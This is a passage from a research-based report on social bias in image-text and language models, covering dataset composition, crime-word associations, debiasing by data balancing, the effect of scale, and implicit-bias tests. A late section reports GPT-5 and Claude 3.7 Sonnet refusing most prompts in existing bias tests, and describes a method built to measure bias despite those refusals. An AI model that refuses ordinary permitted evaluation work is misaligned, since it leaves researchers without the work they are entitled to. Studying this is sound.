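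About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. The classifier labelled about 28% of the boxes White, roughly four times as many as Black, the next largest group. It could not assign a race or ethnicity to more than half of the boxes. Only 17% of images showed men and women together. CC12M, another set of captioned web images, had a similar make-up.

### Who appears with crime words

Girrbach and colleagues next collected every image whose caption contained one of 63 crime-related words, such as "thief", "arrest" or "fraud". They compared each group's share of these images with its share of all images. If a group makes up 2% of all images and 6% of those with crime words, the change is +200%.

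| Perceived group | Change in share among images with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The share of people labelled Middle Eastern tripled, from a small base. Some of the increase may be labelling error, because the classifier learned the category from pictures whose captions named the region. It may therefore rely partly on clothing or setting and apply the label too readily to news photographs from war zones. The word list also includes "battery", which more often means the kind in a phone, and "prosecution", which may appear in the caption of a lawyer's picture. The count does not separate suspects from police officers, victims and bystanders. CLIP's training doesn't distinguish them either, so a model could still learn the link with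 crime.

Whether the data treats men or women worse depends on what the researcher measures. Among captions that were not neutral, software rated 33% of those for pictures of men as negative, compared with 21% for pictures of women. The highest figure for any ethnic group was 40%, for people labelled Middle Eastern. A hate-speech detector, however, gave higher scores to captions of pictures of women. Its training examples concentrated on hatred of women and immigrants, and many of its highest scores went to sexual content.

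### Comparing the data with the models

To see whether CLIP had learned these patterns, Girrbach and colleagues measured how strongly it associates a word $c$ with each gender:

$$d(c) = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in F}\cos(x, c) - \text{mean}_{y \in M}\cos(y, c)}{\text{std}_{w \in F \cup M}\cos(w, c)}$$

Here $F$ is a set of pictures of women, $M$ is a set of pictures of men, and std is the standard deviation, the typical spread of the cosines around their average. Suppose "nurse" has an average cosine of 0.24 with the women's pictures and 0.22 with the men's, and the standard deviation over all the pictures is 0.025. Then $d$ is 0.02/0.025, or 0.8, which means the word is closer on average to the women's pictures by 0.8 standard deviations. A negative $d$ would mean it is closer to the men's. Without the division, a difference of 0.02 would be hard to judge, because CLIP's cosines lie close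 together.

For the data, they took pictures that showed only women or only men and had the word in their captions, and calculated the share that showed women. They plotted the two measures against each other for 2,261 words that name social roles or occupations and occur at least 100 times each in the captions.

R² is the fraction of the variation in one measure that a straight-line fit accounts for. It was 0.71 with pictures from LAION-400M itself, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two other sets of pictures. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. The team also used two versions of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image program, to generate 100 pictures for each word, and compared the share of women in them with the share in LAION-400M. R² was 0.64 and 0.63, although Stable Diffusion had been trained on parts of a larger LAION collection.

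The paper summarises this as 60–70% of gender bias being predictable from co-occurrence. This figure is an R², so it measures how well the data predicts *differences between words*, not how much bias would disappear if the data were balanced. If CLIP shifted every word towards men by the same amount, R² would not change. There are signs of such a shift. Words that appeared about equally often with women and men tended to lean male in CLIP, and Stable Diffusion drew mainly men for many words that appeared mostly with women.

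The fit is also a correlation. These CLIP models learned only from LAION-400M, so their associations must come largely from something in that dataset, but the fit doesn't show which part. Captions with "nurse" also mention hospitals, uniforms and care, and those words may have their own links to women. Balancing the number of women and men in pictures of nurses, without changing anything else, might shrink the association a lot or only a little.

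Links of this kind, through a third word or object, may explain some of the variation that the straight line did not. Mislabelled pictures and words with few captions would also weaken the fit. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only one to three points. Within a set of 59 crime words, the correlation was weak, though nearly all were associated more with men than with women in both the data and CLIP.

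The result for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not White. The tripled share of Middle Eastern people is therefore a finding about the captions, and this study does not show that CLIP learned it. A separate test found evidence of racial bias in CLIP itself. In this 2021 test, described by Girrbach and colleagues, Agarwal and others had OpenAI's CLIP classify 10,000 photographs of faces, with labels for criminals and animals among the choices. CLIP gave crime labels more often to men and non-human labels most often to Black people. Nobody outside OpenAI can trace those errors to particular captions.

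### Whether models amplify the bias in their data

A model amplifies a bias when its output is more skewed than its training data. For example, if "she" is the right word in nine out of ten cases, a tool that always picks the most probable word will write "she" in all ten. The evidence for image generators is harder to interpret. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) compared Stable Diffusion's images of various occupations with training images whose captions named the same occupations. The model initially appeared to amplify gender bias by 12.57% on average.

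But captions often indicate a person's gender, directly or through other details, and researchers' prompts usually don't. Suppose 1,000 captions contain the word "president". In 700 of them nothing hints at gender, and 90% of their pictures show men. The other 300 contain gender cues, such as "she" or "her husband", and 50% of their pictures show men. Overall, 78% of the pictures show men. A model that draws men 90% of the time when asked for "a photo of a president" matches the pictures whose captions resemble the prompt, though it appears to add 12 percentage points of bias when compared with all 1,000.

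The paper therefore concludes that the first figure cannot be attributed to the model alone. For the same reason, *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), a later study of image generators, does not estimate a baseline from LAION's captions and compares only how generation settings change the bias. The same doubt applies to the S-shaped pattern that Girrbach and colleagues suspect in Stable Diffusion, in which moderate imbalances in the data become extreme ones in the pictures. This matters for working out the cause, but less for users, who in the invented example get pictures of men nine times in ten whatever the cause.

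### Swapping pronouns and training again

Comparing models trained on different collections gives slightly better evidence of what causes bias. Girrbach and colleagues describe a study by Al Sahili and others that compared CLIP models of equal size, each trained on 400 million image-text pairs. The model trained on LAION-400M had more gender bias, and the one trained on OpenAI's private collection had more racial bias. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) compared models more broadly, using 26 tests of association, and also found that the choice of training data predicts a model's bias. But two web collections differ in many ways at once, so to find the effect of a single property, researchers have to change that property and hold the rest fixed.

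In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of changing pronouns in training text, using a family of language models built for such experiments. Every model trained on the same text in the same order, and the team saved copies along the way. They changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the last 7% of the text, then resumed training from a copy saved just before that point. They did this for four models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also changed the last 21%.

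WinoBias tests models on sentences with two occupations and a pronoun. After the change, models of every size chose the stereotyped pronoun less often, and the largest went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposite. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a less stereotyped version, bias also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models. The CrowS-Pairs scores fluctuated during training, and the researchers could not tell whether the models or the test caused the fluctuations. The change had little effect on ordinary word prediction.

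This is good evidence that pronoun counts affect bias, because nothing else in the text changed. But it doesn't show how to make a model fair, since the last part of the text had hardly any masculine pronouns left.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made a narrower change to the public training data of OLMo 2, a newer model, and tested it at one billion and seven billion parameters. They swapped pronouns only in documents that named an occupation for which the model showed bias, and only to counter the stereotype. Retraining on identical text can give slightly different results, so they ran each version three times and repeated the original training for comparison. Bias on WinoBias fell in both models, for occupations stereotyped as male and as female. The smaller model started with more bias and lost more of it. The runs covered only brief stretches of early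 training, and nobody continued them to see whether the bias would return.

The same team used facts to test how far direct co-occurrence explains what a model learns. A model that has just learned that Paris is the capital of France has usually read documents containing both names. When the researchers replaced every such document in the latest stretch of training, at most 4.7% of the text, accuracy on the newly learned facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always guessing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned *either* name removed the learning completely, but required replacing 17–44% of the documents. Direct co-occurrence was therefore one cause of the learning, but not the only one. The same may be true of stereotypes, which would fit the scatter around the straight line for CLIP.

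Both of these studies changed only part of the training. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, retrained whole models from scratch, which was practical because the models were small and learned from about 100 million words. One run took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, an older language model. Male words made up 2.07% of the training text and female words 1.03%.

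The researchers first added a gender-reversed copy of each sentence that contained a gendered word, which made the text 59% longer. Bias stopped growing during training, and accuracy on grammar and general knowledge ended near its original level. To test whether the balance or the repetition made the difference, they also trained on text with the same number of randomly chosen sentences duplicated. Accuracy fell as much, but bias fell only slightly. The result held in four runs with different random starting points. Using a language model to swap references to gender and race at random throughout the text worked better and slightly improved accuracy.

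They also deleted the 3.4% of sentences that software had marked as toxic or hateful. Bias fell substantially and accuracy fell slightly. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences reduced accuracy as much but reduced bias less. Rewriting the toxic sentences politely with Llama 3.3 70B had surprisingly little effect, perhaps because it introduced that model's own biases. These results support removing toxic text, but a filter for a web corpus would also have to avoid removing a great deal of African American English, as C4's blocklist did.

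These small models fill in missing words rather than write answers, and the bias tests only check which of several sentences or words they score highest. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using the small models to find promising methods, which would then need testing on larger models.

### Balancing the data behind CLIP

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the largest set of retraining experiments. In *CLIP the Bias*, they trained more than 150 CLIP models on image-text pairs from Google's WebLI collection and distinguished two kinds of bias. Representation bias is a general lean towards one gender, as when a model rates "man" more likely than "woman" for pictures that show neither. Association bias is a link between a gender and something specific, such as an occupation. If a model matches "nurse" to 12% of pictures of women and 4% of pictures of men, its association bias for nurses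 is 8 percentage points.

They balanced the data by giving each pair a weight $q$ between 0 and 1, the probability of keeping it. Apart from a small tolerance, the weights had to satisfy

$$\text{mean}\big[\,q\,(s - \pi)\,y\,\big] = 0$$

for every occupation. Here $s$ is 1 if the pair involves a woman and 0 if not, $\pi$ is the share of women the researchers want, and $y$ is 1 if the pair involves the occupation. Suppose a collection has 80 pictures of female nurses and 20 of male nurses, and the target is one half. Keeping all 20 men and a quarter of the women satisfies the equation, but leaves only 40 of the 100 pictures. Across the whole collection the cost was lower, and the team could keep 90% of the pairs.

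Even with occupations balanced by gender, CLIP could still link pilots with men, because a cockpit looks like other machinery, and machinery appears with men elsewhere in the data. The team therefore made a second version of the data that also separated gender from things that could create such indirect links, including "computer" and "briefcase".

Both versions reduced both kinds of bias. Adding the go-betweens reduced representation bias further, especially in models with larger vectors and more training data. But it reduced association bias less than balancing the occupations alone did, probably because the method could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

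Timing also affects the two kinds of bias differently. The researchers trained each model on a billion pairs, switching between original and balanced data at different points. Representation bias depended mostly on whichever data came last, even if it was used for only the final 10% of training. A developer could therefore reduce this bias with a short extra round of training on balanced data. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that came first or last, so the researchers recommend balancing from the start.

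Balancing the data slightly improved average accuracy at classifying images but worsened it at matching pictures with captions. It had mostly removed pictures of people, which are scarce in most classification tests but make up over 40% of COCO, a standard set for caption matching. The models could still tell men from women about as well as before.

The loss did not appear in a later pair of models, which used the SigLIP design and data that the team had also filtered to remove poorly matching captions. The bias figures below come from showing the model one random picture of a man and one of a woman and asking which person has a given occupation. Zero means it picks each gender equally often, and 100 means it always picks the same one. The table shows the figure for the most biased occupation.

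| Test | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Association bias, FairFace (faces) | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Association bias, UTKFace (faces) | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Association bias, MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| ImageNet, zero-shot accuracy | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| COCO, right caption among the top five | 86.0% | 87.1% |

On FairFace, a gap of 38.8 means that the model picked one gender about 69% of the time, which fell to 65% with balanced data. Balancing removed only between an eighth and just over a quarter of the measured bias, without reducing accuracy. The program that labelled gender and occupation will have missed some cases, and many more proxies link the two than any list can cover.

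In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) worked out when balanced data produces a fair model. They found that in many cases balancing does not remove only the unwanted link, and that it can interfere with other remedies. Someone balancing a dataset therefore needs to know why two things are correlated, as well as how often they occur together.

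Developers have begun to use such methods in released models. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports training a family of publicly available image and text encoders with "de-biasing filters" and tests how strongly the models associate random objects with a gender. The new models also used multilingual data, extra training objectives and a different way of selecting examples, so comparing them with the older SigLIP models cannot show how much the filters contributed.

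## Whether more data or larger models reduce the gaps

Balancing a dataset takes deliberate work, and developers have more often improved models by collecting more data and training larger models on it. Larger datasets and models have raised scores on standard tests for years, but whether they also help the groups and objects that models handle worst depends on the cause of the problem. In Suresh and Guttag's examples, more data fixed the smile detector but not the hiring program.

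### Accuracy and the logarithm of frequency

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how the number of training examples of a concept affects a model's performance on it. They took 4,029 concepts, such as objects, scenes and activities, from 27 standard tests and counted how often each appeared in five collections of image-text pairs, the largest being LAION-400M. A pair counted only if the caption named the concept and an image-tagging program found it in the picture. They then tested 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators trained on these collections.

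CLIP's accuracy on a concept rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the concept's frequency:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} f$$

Here $f$ is the number of training pairs that show the concept, $b$ is the gain in percentage points each time $f$ grows tenfold, and $a$ is a constant. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 therefore helps about as much as going from 100,000 to a million.

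If one object is 16 times rarer than another, it is about 1.2 tenfold steps behind, because the base-10 logarithm of 16 is about 1.2. The slope $b$ varies between models and tests. The table below uses a slope of 10 points per step, and all its figures are invented.

| Collection | Common object | Rare object | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 160,000 pairs, 70% | 10,000 pairs, 58% | 12 points |
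| Ten times larger | 1,600,000 pairs, 80% | 100,000 pairs, 68% | 12 points |
| Original plus 150,000 pairs of the rare object | 160,000 pairs, 70% | 160,000 pairs, 70% | None |

A tenfold larger crawl improves results for both objects equally, so the gap stays the same, much as the Microsoft team found for disability objects. Raising the rare object to 70% this way would take a crawl 16 times larger, from 400 million pairs to 6.4 billion, for example. Collecting pictures of the rare object specifically would reach the same level with 150,000 pairs.

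This calculation goes a little beyond the evidence, because it relies on a straight line that compares different concepts within one collection, and that line may not still apply when the collection grows. The line also can't continue forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Once accuracy on the common object gets close to that limit, accuracy on the rare one can catch up.

Rare things may also be harder to recognise for reasons other than their rarity. The 290 rarest concepts in the study included the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, which are easy to confuse with other snakes and birds. Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test images from a collection of 200 million. A model trained on the rest did worse overall but still followed the line relating concept frequency to performance. Models trained on 30 million computer-generated pairs also followed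 it. The result with computer-generated pairs makes difficulty a less likely explanation, because they had a different mix of common and rare concepts.

More than two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent relative to the size of the collections. The collections also tended to lack the same concepts. Concept frequencies correlated at 0.63 to 0.97 between collections, even though their makers had filtered them in very different ways. A developer who adds another web crawl will therefore mostly get more of what the first one contained.

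Larger models may need fewer examples to learn a concept. Udandarao and colleagues tested 40 CLIP models on the 290 rarest concepts and found accuracy up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. The largest models seemed to be closing this gap, but larger models are often trained on more data too.

### Training on 100 billion pairs

The largest test of data size comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained SigLIP models on 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, and on random samples of one billion and 10 billion of them. They removed harmful images and personal information but did not filter for quality or language. Every model processed 100 billion pairs in total, so those trained on the smallest sample went through it 100 times. The figures below are for the largest model.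 The household photographs come from Dollar Street, which Pouget and colleagues also used.

| Test | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 70.4% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| Naming landmarks worldwide | 51.9% | 59.9% | 61.2% |
| Naming household objects | 50.0% | 51.4% | 52.6% |
| Telling where a household photo was taken | 35.4% | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| Gap between income groups on household objects | 32.2 points | 33.0 points | 32.1 points |
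| How often "male" beats "female" for a random image | 86.8% | 85.0% | 86.6% |

Increasing the training data from 10 to 100 billion image-text pairs made a significant difference on the tests of cultural diversity but not on the mostly Western tests. The largest gain in the table was in identifying where a photo was taken. Naming the objects in those same photos, which is what a blind person needs when asking what is on the kitchen counter, improved by only 1.2 points.

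The additional data also helped languages with little text online, such as Telugu, which made up 0.036% of the pairs. Wang and colleagues then raised the share of seven such languages to 1% each. Matching images with captions improved further in these languages and got slightly worse in the others.

The paper concludes that more data reduces differences in accuracy between groups, but its figures hardly support this for income. As the training data grew from one billion to 100 billion pairs, the income gap fell by 3.5 points in the smallest model, rose by 0.7 in the middle one and stayed level in the largest. The evidence is slightly stronger for regions. On GeoDE, another collection of household objects, the largest model's regional gap fell from 3.6 points to 2.7.

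More data also did not reduce the preference for "male" or the links between gender and occupations. The theory of CLIP's training predicts this result, because the smaller sets were random samples of the full one and all three had nearly the same proportions. In the earlier example of ten "nurse" captions, a collection ten times larger would have 80 pictures of women and 20 of men, and the pointwise mutual information would still be 0.69.

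To see whether the larger dataset would improve a model that writes text, the team attached its image encoders to PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images. Training the encoder on 100 billion pairs instead of one billion raised the average score by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Most of the tasks in that average did not test cultural knowledge, so a model that describes images could still benefit in ways the average does not show.

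An earlier study suggested that improvements in models can even widen the accuracy gap between regions. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested 98 vision models on household objects. On Dollar Street, the gap between Europe and Africa was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. Accuracy rose in both regions, but almost twice as fast in Europe.

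Some of that widening is arithmetic, because the gap between regions can only be small when a model recognises almost nothing or nearly everything. Between those extremes, the gap grows if the model learns European objects first. This may be why regional gaps are smaller on GeoDE, where accuracy is much higher. Wang and colleagues' largest model correctly named about 95% of the objects in GeoDE.

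Richards and colleagues also retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet-trained model on a small amount of more representative data, part of the 38,000-image Dollar Street dataset. The regional gap on other Dollar Street images fell from 17.1 points to 5.5. Some of this drop could come from the model learning how Dollar Street labels its images, but the gap also fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points on GeoDE, which the model had not trained on.

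Image generators have not steadily improved in this respect either. *GeoDiv* (2026) compared four of them across 16 countries and found that the newer ones produced less varied objects and backgrounds.

### Hateful captions and the label "criminal"

A larger collection can also contain a higher proportion of hateful or aggressive text. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, a later collection of about two billion English image-caption pairs. A hate-speech detector flagged 0.298% of 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 0.344% of 12.8 million captions from LAION-2B-en as hateful, aggressive or targeted at a person or group.

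The paper reports a 12% increase, a cautious figure that compares the top of the likely range for the smaller collection with the bottom of the range for the larger one. Comparing the two rates directly gives a 15% increase, or about 46 more flagged captions per 100,000 in the larger collection.

The increase in hateful captions is statistically solid, but the dataset's larger size may not be the cause. LAION also loosened its CLIP-score filter, lowering the threshold from 0.30 to 0.28. The hate detector also makes mistakes, such as giving a score of 0.90 to a political headline about Joe Biden's spending and illegal immigrants. Filtering images alone will not reliably remove hateful captions, since 0.24% of the captions on images that LAION's filter rated safe still scored above 0.5 for hate.

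A second study, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), tested models trained on the two collections. It used 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Dataset, in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and has stated their own race and gender. For each portrait, the model chose one of eight labels: "human being", four labels for animals, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The study covered 14 trained models, but only three designs were available in versions trained on each collection: ViT-B-16 and ViT-B-32, with about 150 million parameters each, and ViT-L-14, with 428 million. The table shows how often each model chose "criminal" for men, first when trained on LAION-400M and then on LAION-2B-en.

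| Men's stated race | ViT-B-16 | ViT-B-32 | ViT-L-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 89% → 49% | 99% → 80% | 12% → 77% |
| Latino | 84% → 38% | 98% → 51% | 2% → 71% |
| White | 63% → 27% | 89% → 33% | 8% → 61% |
| Asian | 42% → 10% | 89% → 10% | 0% → 29% |

More data made the label "criminal" much rarer in both smaller models and much more common in the larger one. For Black men, however, "suspicious person" fell in the larger model by about as much as "criminal" rose, and "human being" gained only about one point, so the change was mostly from one insulting label to another. Results did worsen for White women, for whom "human being" fell by 56 points. Birhane and colleagues also report that animal labels became less common with more data, but these were already close to zero, and no group's figure fell by as much as two points.

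The exact percentages are weak evidence because, as in the white cane example, the model had to choose one of eight options, seven of which were insulting. Birhane and colleagues warn that different labels or wording could reverse the results. The rise also comes from a single pair of models, which may have differed in other training settings. However, all six models chose "criminal" more often for Black men than for White men.

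### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy can hide a failure that affects few people. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst. A common test uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and requires the model to classify whether each person is blonde. Few of the blonde people are men, so a model can do well on average by using gender as a clue. The figures below are invented.

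| Group | Pictures | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blonde women | 150 | 135 | 90% |
| Blonde men | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Other women | 440 | 418 | 95% |
| Other men | 400 | 392 | 98% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The average accuracy is 95% and the worst-group accuracy is 50%.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, measured this for 194 openly available models. Besides CelebA, they used UrbanCars, a set of artificial pictures of a city or country car against a city or country background, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. The model has to name the type of car, and both the background and the object can mislead it. The combinations of car, background and object form eight groups of pictures, none of which represents a group of people.

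The table shows rank correlations, which are 1 when two measures put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training pairs | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models did better on ImageNet, but size barely predicted how well a model would do on UrbanCars. Models with more training data tended to do better on all three tests. Since the models differed in many other ways, Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons in which only model size changed. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars, the larger model was 4.2 points worse on average, but it was better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, sometimes by more than 40 points. In one series of four models, worst-group accuracy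 was 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%, from smallest to largest. These results suggest that size has no dependable effect, and are weak evidence that it does harm.

The results for different groups of images in UrbanCars suggest why. When the background and the object both matched the car, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52. When both were misleading, it fell to 0.16, while the correlation between the amount of data and accuracy stayed at about 0.54. Larger models may be getting better at using context, which helps only when the context is typical. The context would be atypical in a blind person's photo of a milk carton on a bathroom shelf, for example.

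### Curated data that helps on one test and hurts on another

The choice of data made the largest difference in this study. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a collection chosen by a trained filter, averaged 78.7% on the worst group in UrbanCars, while models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this 25-point gap to curation alone, but their other results make that doubtful. DFNDR-2B also adds the outputs of other models to the training pairs. DFN-2B, which uses the same kind of filter without this addition, averaged 62.8%. The filtered DataComp-1B and the unfiltered CommonPool-1B tied at 62.0%, although on CelebA the filtered one averaged 81.1% and the unfiltered one 52.7%.

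Curation can also remove data that other users need. Wang and colleagues used CLIP to select five billion English image-text pairs and compared them with an equally large random sample of English pairs. Models trained on the selected pairs did better on Western tests and worse on tests of cultural diversity. Pouget and colleagues had found a similar loss from filtering by language, but both of Wang's sets were in English, so the loss there came from the quality filter.

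The findings conflict most on DFN data. DFN-5B had the highest worst-group accuracy on CelebA of all the collections in Sarridis and colleagues' comparison and came second on UrbanCars. Yet *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* found the most bias in models trained on DFN data, and no significant effect of model size or data size across 131 CLIP models. That study measured how strongly models associate groups of people with pleasant and unpleasant words or pictures. A model can judge hair colour without relying on gender and still associate White faces more strongly than Black faces with pleasant words.

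The way the study combined its tests may also explain some of the conflict. Eight of its 26 tests compared flowers with insects, or musical instruments with weapons, and did not involve people. More accurate models linked flowers and instruments with pleasantness more strongly. A high combined score for DFN data could therefore partly reflect better learning of harmless associations.

In text models too, the effect of size depends on what researchers measure. In *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained BERT in four sizes. As size increased, models trained on web text became more toxic, and models trained on moderated sources such as Wikipedia showed stronger gender stereotypes. On practical tasks, however, bias generally decreased with size, regardless of the training text.

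## What later training removes and what it leaves

Post-training changes what a model writes about groups of people. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) gave 77 language models openings such as "We are" to complete. Nearly all the models without post-training wrote completions that favoured the speaker's group and disparaged others, but only some of the post-trained models did.

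Post-training could reduce biased answers either by weakening the associations a model learned from co-occurrence in its training data or by teaching it when not to express them. The model's answers to direct questions look the same in both cases.

### Direct and indirect tests

An explicit test is a direct question about a group, such as "Are men better at leadership?" The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) notes that a model may reject the premise of such a question and warn against gender bias. In an implicit test, researchers give the model a task that doesn't call for an opinion about a group, vary a cue to who is involved, and compare the results. The terms come from psychology, but for a language model "implicit" describes only how bias is measured and doesn't imply an unconscious mind.

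GPT-4 did very well on explicit tests of bias. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, asked it questions such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one White, hadn't worked hard enough to keep their job. When there was too little information to decide, GPT-4 gave that answer 98% of the time.

### The same message in two dialects

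Linguists study prejudice with "matched guises", in which people hear the same content in two dialects and judge the speakers. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this method for language models. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English, and put both versions into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be", none of which mentioned race. They then compared the models' probabilities for the next word. If "lazy" had a probability of 0.4% after the African American English version and 0.2% after the standard one (invented figures), the dialect alone would have doubled it.

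The 12 models were versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A preprint of the same work, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the words GPT-4 linked most strongly with the dialect: "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans, the top words were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

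To see what post-training contributed, the researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. The table shows how favourable the top five words were, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| What the prompt contained | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The words "African Americans" or similar | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Text in the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

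The journal version prints the first figure without its minus sign, but the preprint's value fits the reported significance test better.

Human feedback seems to have greatly changed the answers about a named group but left the associations with its dialect almost unchanged. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI changed other things between the two models, and nine prompts are too few to rule out a modest improvement. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing didn't explain the stereotypes.

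All the models also linked speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the words were in African American English and 62.1% when they were in standard English. Real courts don't decide cases this way, and the averages include GPT-2, which was already old. The newest model was a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current models.

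Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the gap exists because common datasets for human feedback contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of training increases implicit bias by making models less aware of race. If a model doesn't interpret "black" as referring to race in a particular prompt, it may not apply what it learned about avoiding racial stereotypes.

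### Sorting words

The best-known implicit test for people, the Implicit Association Test, measures how quickly they sort words into pairs of categories. Bai and colleagues turned it into a written task. The model gets a shuffled list of words and has to put one of two labels, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each. The score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\text{stereotyped words given to A}}{\text{all words given to A}} + \frac{\text{stereotyped words given to B}}{\text{all words given to B}} - 1$$

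where A and B are the two labels. In one answer, GPT-4 gave seven school subjects to "girl", five of them in the arts and humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them sciences. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. A perfect match with the stereotype scores 1, an even split scores 0, and the reverse of the stereotype scores −1.

In spring 2024 the team ran this test on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Claude 3 models and four models based on Llama. On average, the answers leaned towards 19 of the 21 stereotypes. In one example, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black". Using these two words may overstate racial bias, because both have figurative meanings unrelated to people. African and Arabic names, which don't have this problem, produced smaller effects, and Asian and Hispanic names produced none.

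Larger models tended to score higher. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a study of medical uses, found the same pattern, with averages of 0.47 for DeepSeek-Chat, 0.45 for ChatGPT-4o and 0.22 for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B. A small model may score low because it is bad at the task, since random labels average out to zero, so the pattern isn't enough to show that more capable models absorb more prejudice.

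In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the test on newer models, using the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias. They tested the models with and without "reasoning", in which a model writes intermediate steps before it answers.

| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
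| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning reduced measured bias by more than two-thirds in Claude but made no real difference in Gemini or Llama. The figures in the OpenAI row come from two different models, so reasoning may not account for all of the drop there.

Apsel and Jones also tested words with no social content. "Cause" is neutral but usually appears near bad things, and "restore" usually appears near good ones. Reasoning did not weaken these associations in any of the models. It therefore probably lowers the social bias scores by drawing on what Claude and o3 had learned about stereotypes, while leaving the underlying associations in place. Apsel and Jones caution that the lower scores may not extend beyond this test. A tool that must respond instantly, such as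 word prediction, may also not have time for reasoning.

### Photographs of the user

A more basic problem with explicit tests of vision-language models is that the models often refuse to answer, and the few remaining answers are a poor basis for a bias score. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) tried four existing tests, with questions such as whether the person in a picture is a CEO or a secretary. GPT-5 refused 49% to 97% of the prompts, depending on the test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81% to 100%.

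Their alternative presents a photo of a face as the user's own and then gives the model an unrelated task: writing a story about an imaginary person, explaining a college-level term, or answering exam questions. The models never refused, so the researchers could compare the responses to users of different genders and races. The table shows gender scores for six of the 20 models, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 100.

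| Model | Stories | Explanations | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.3 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
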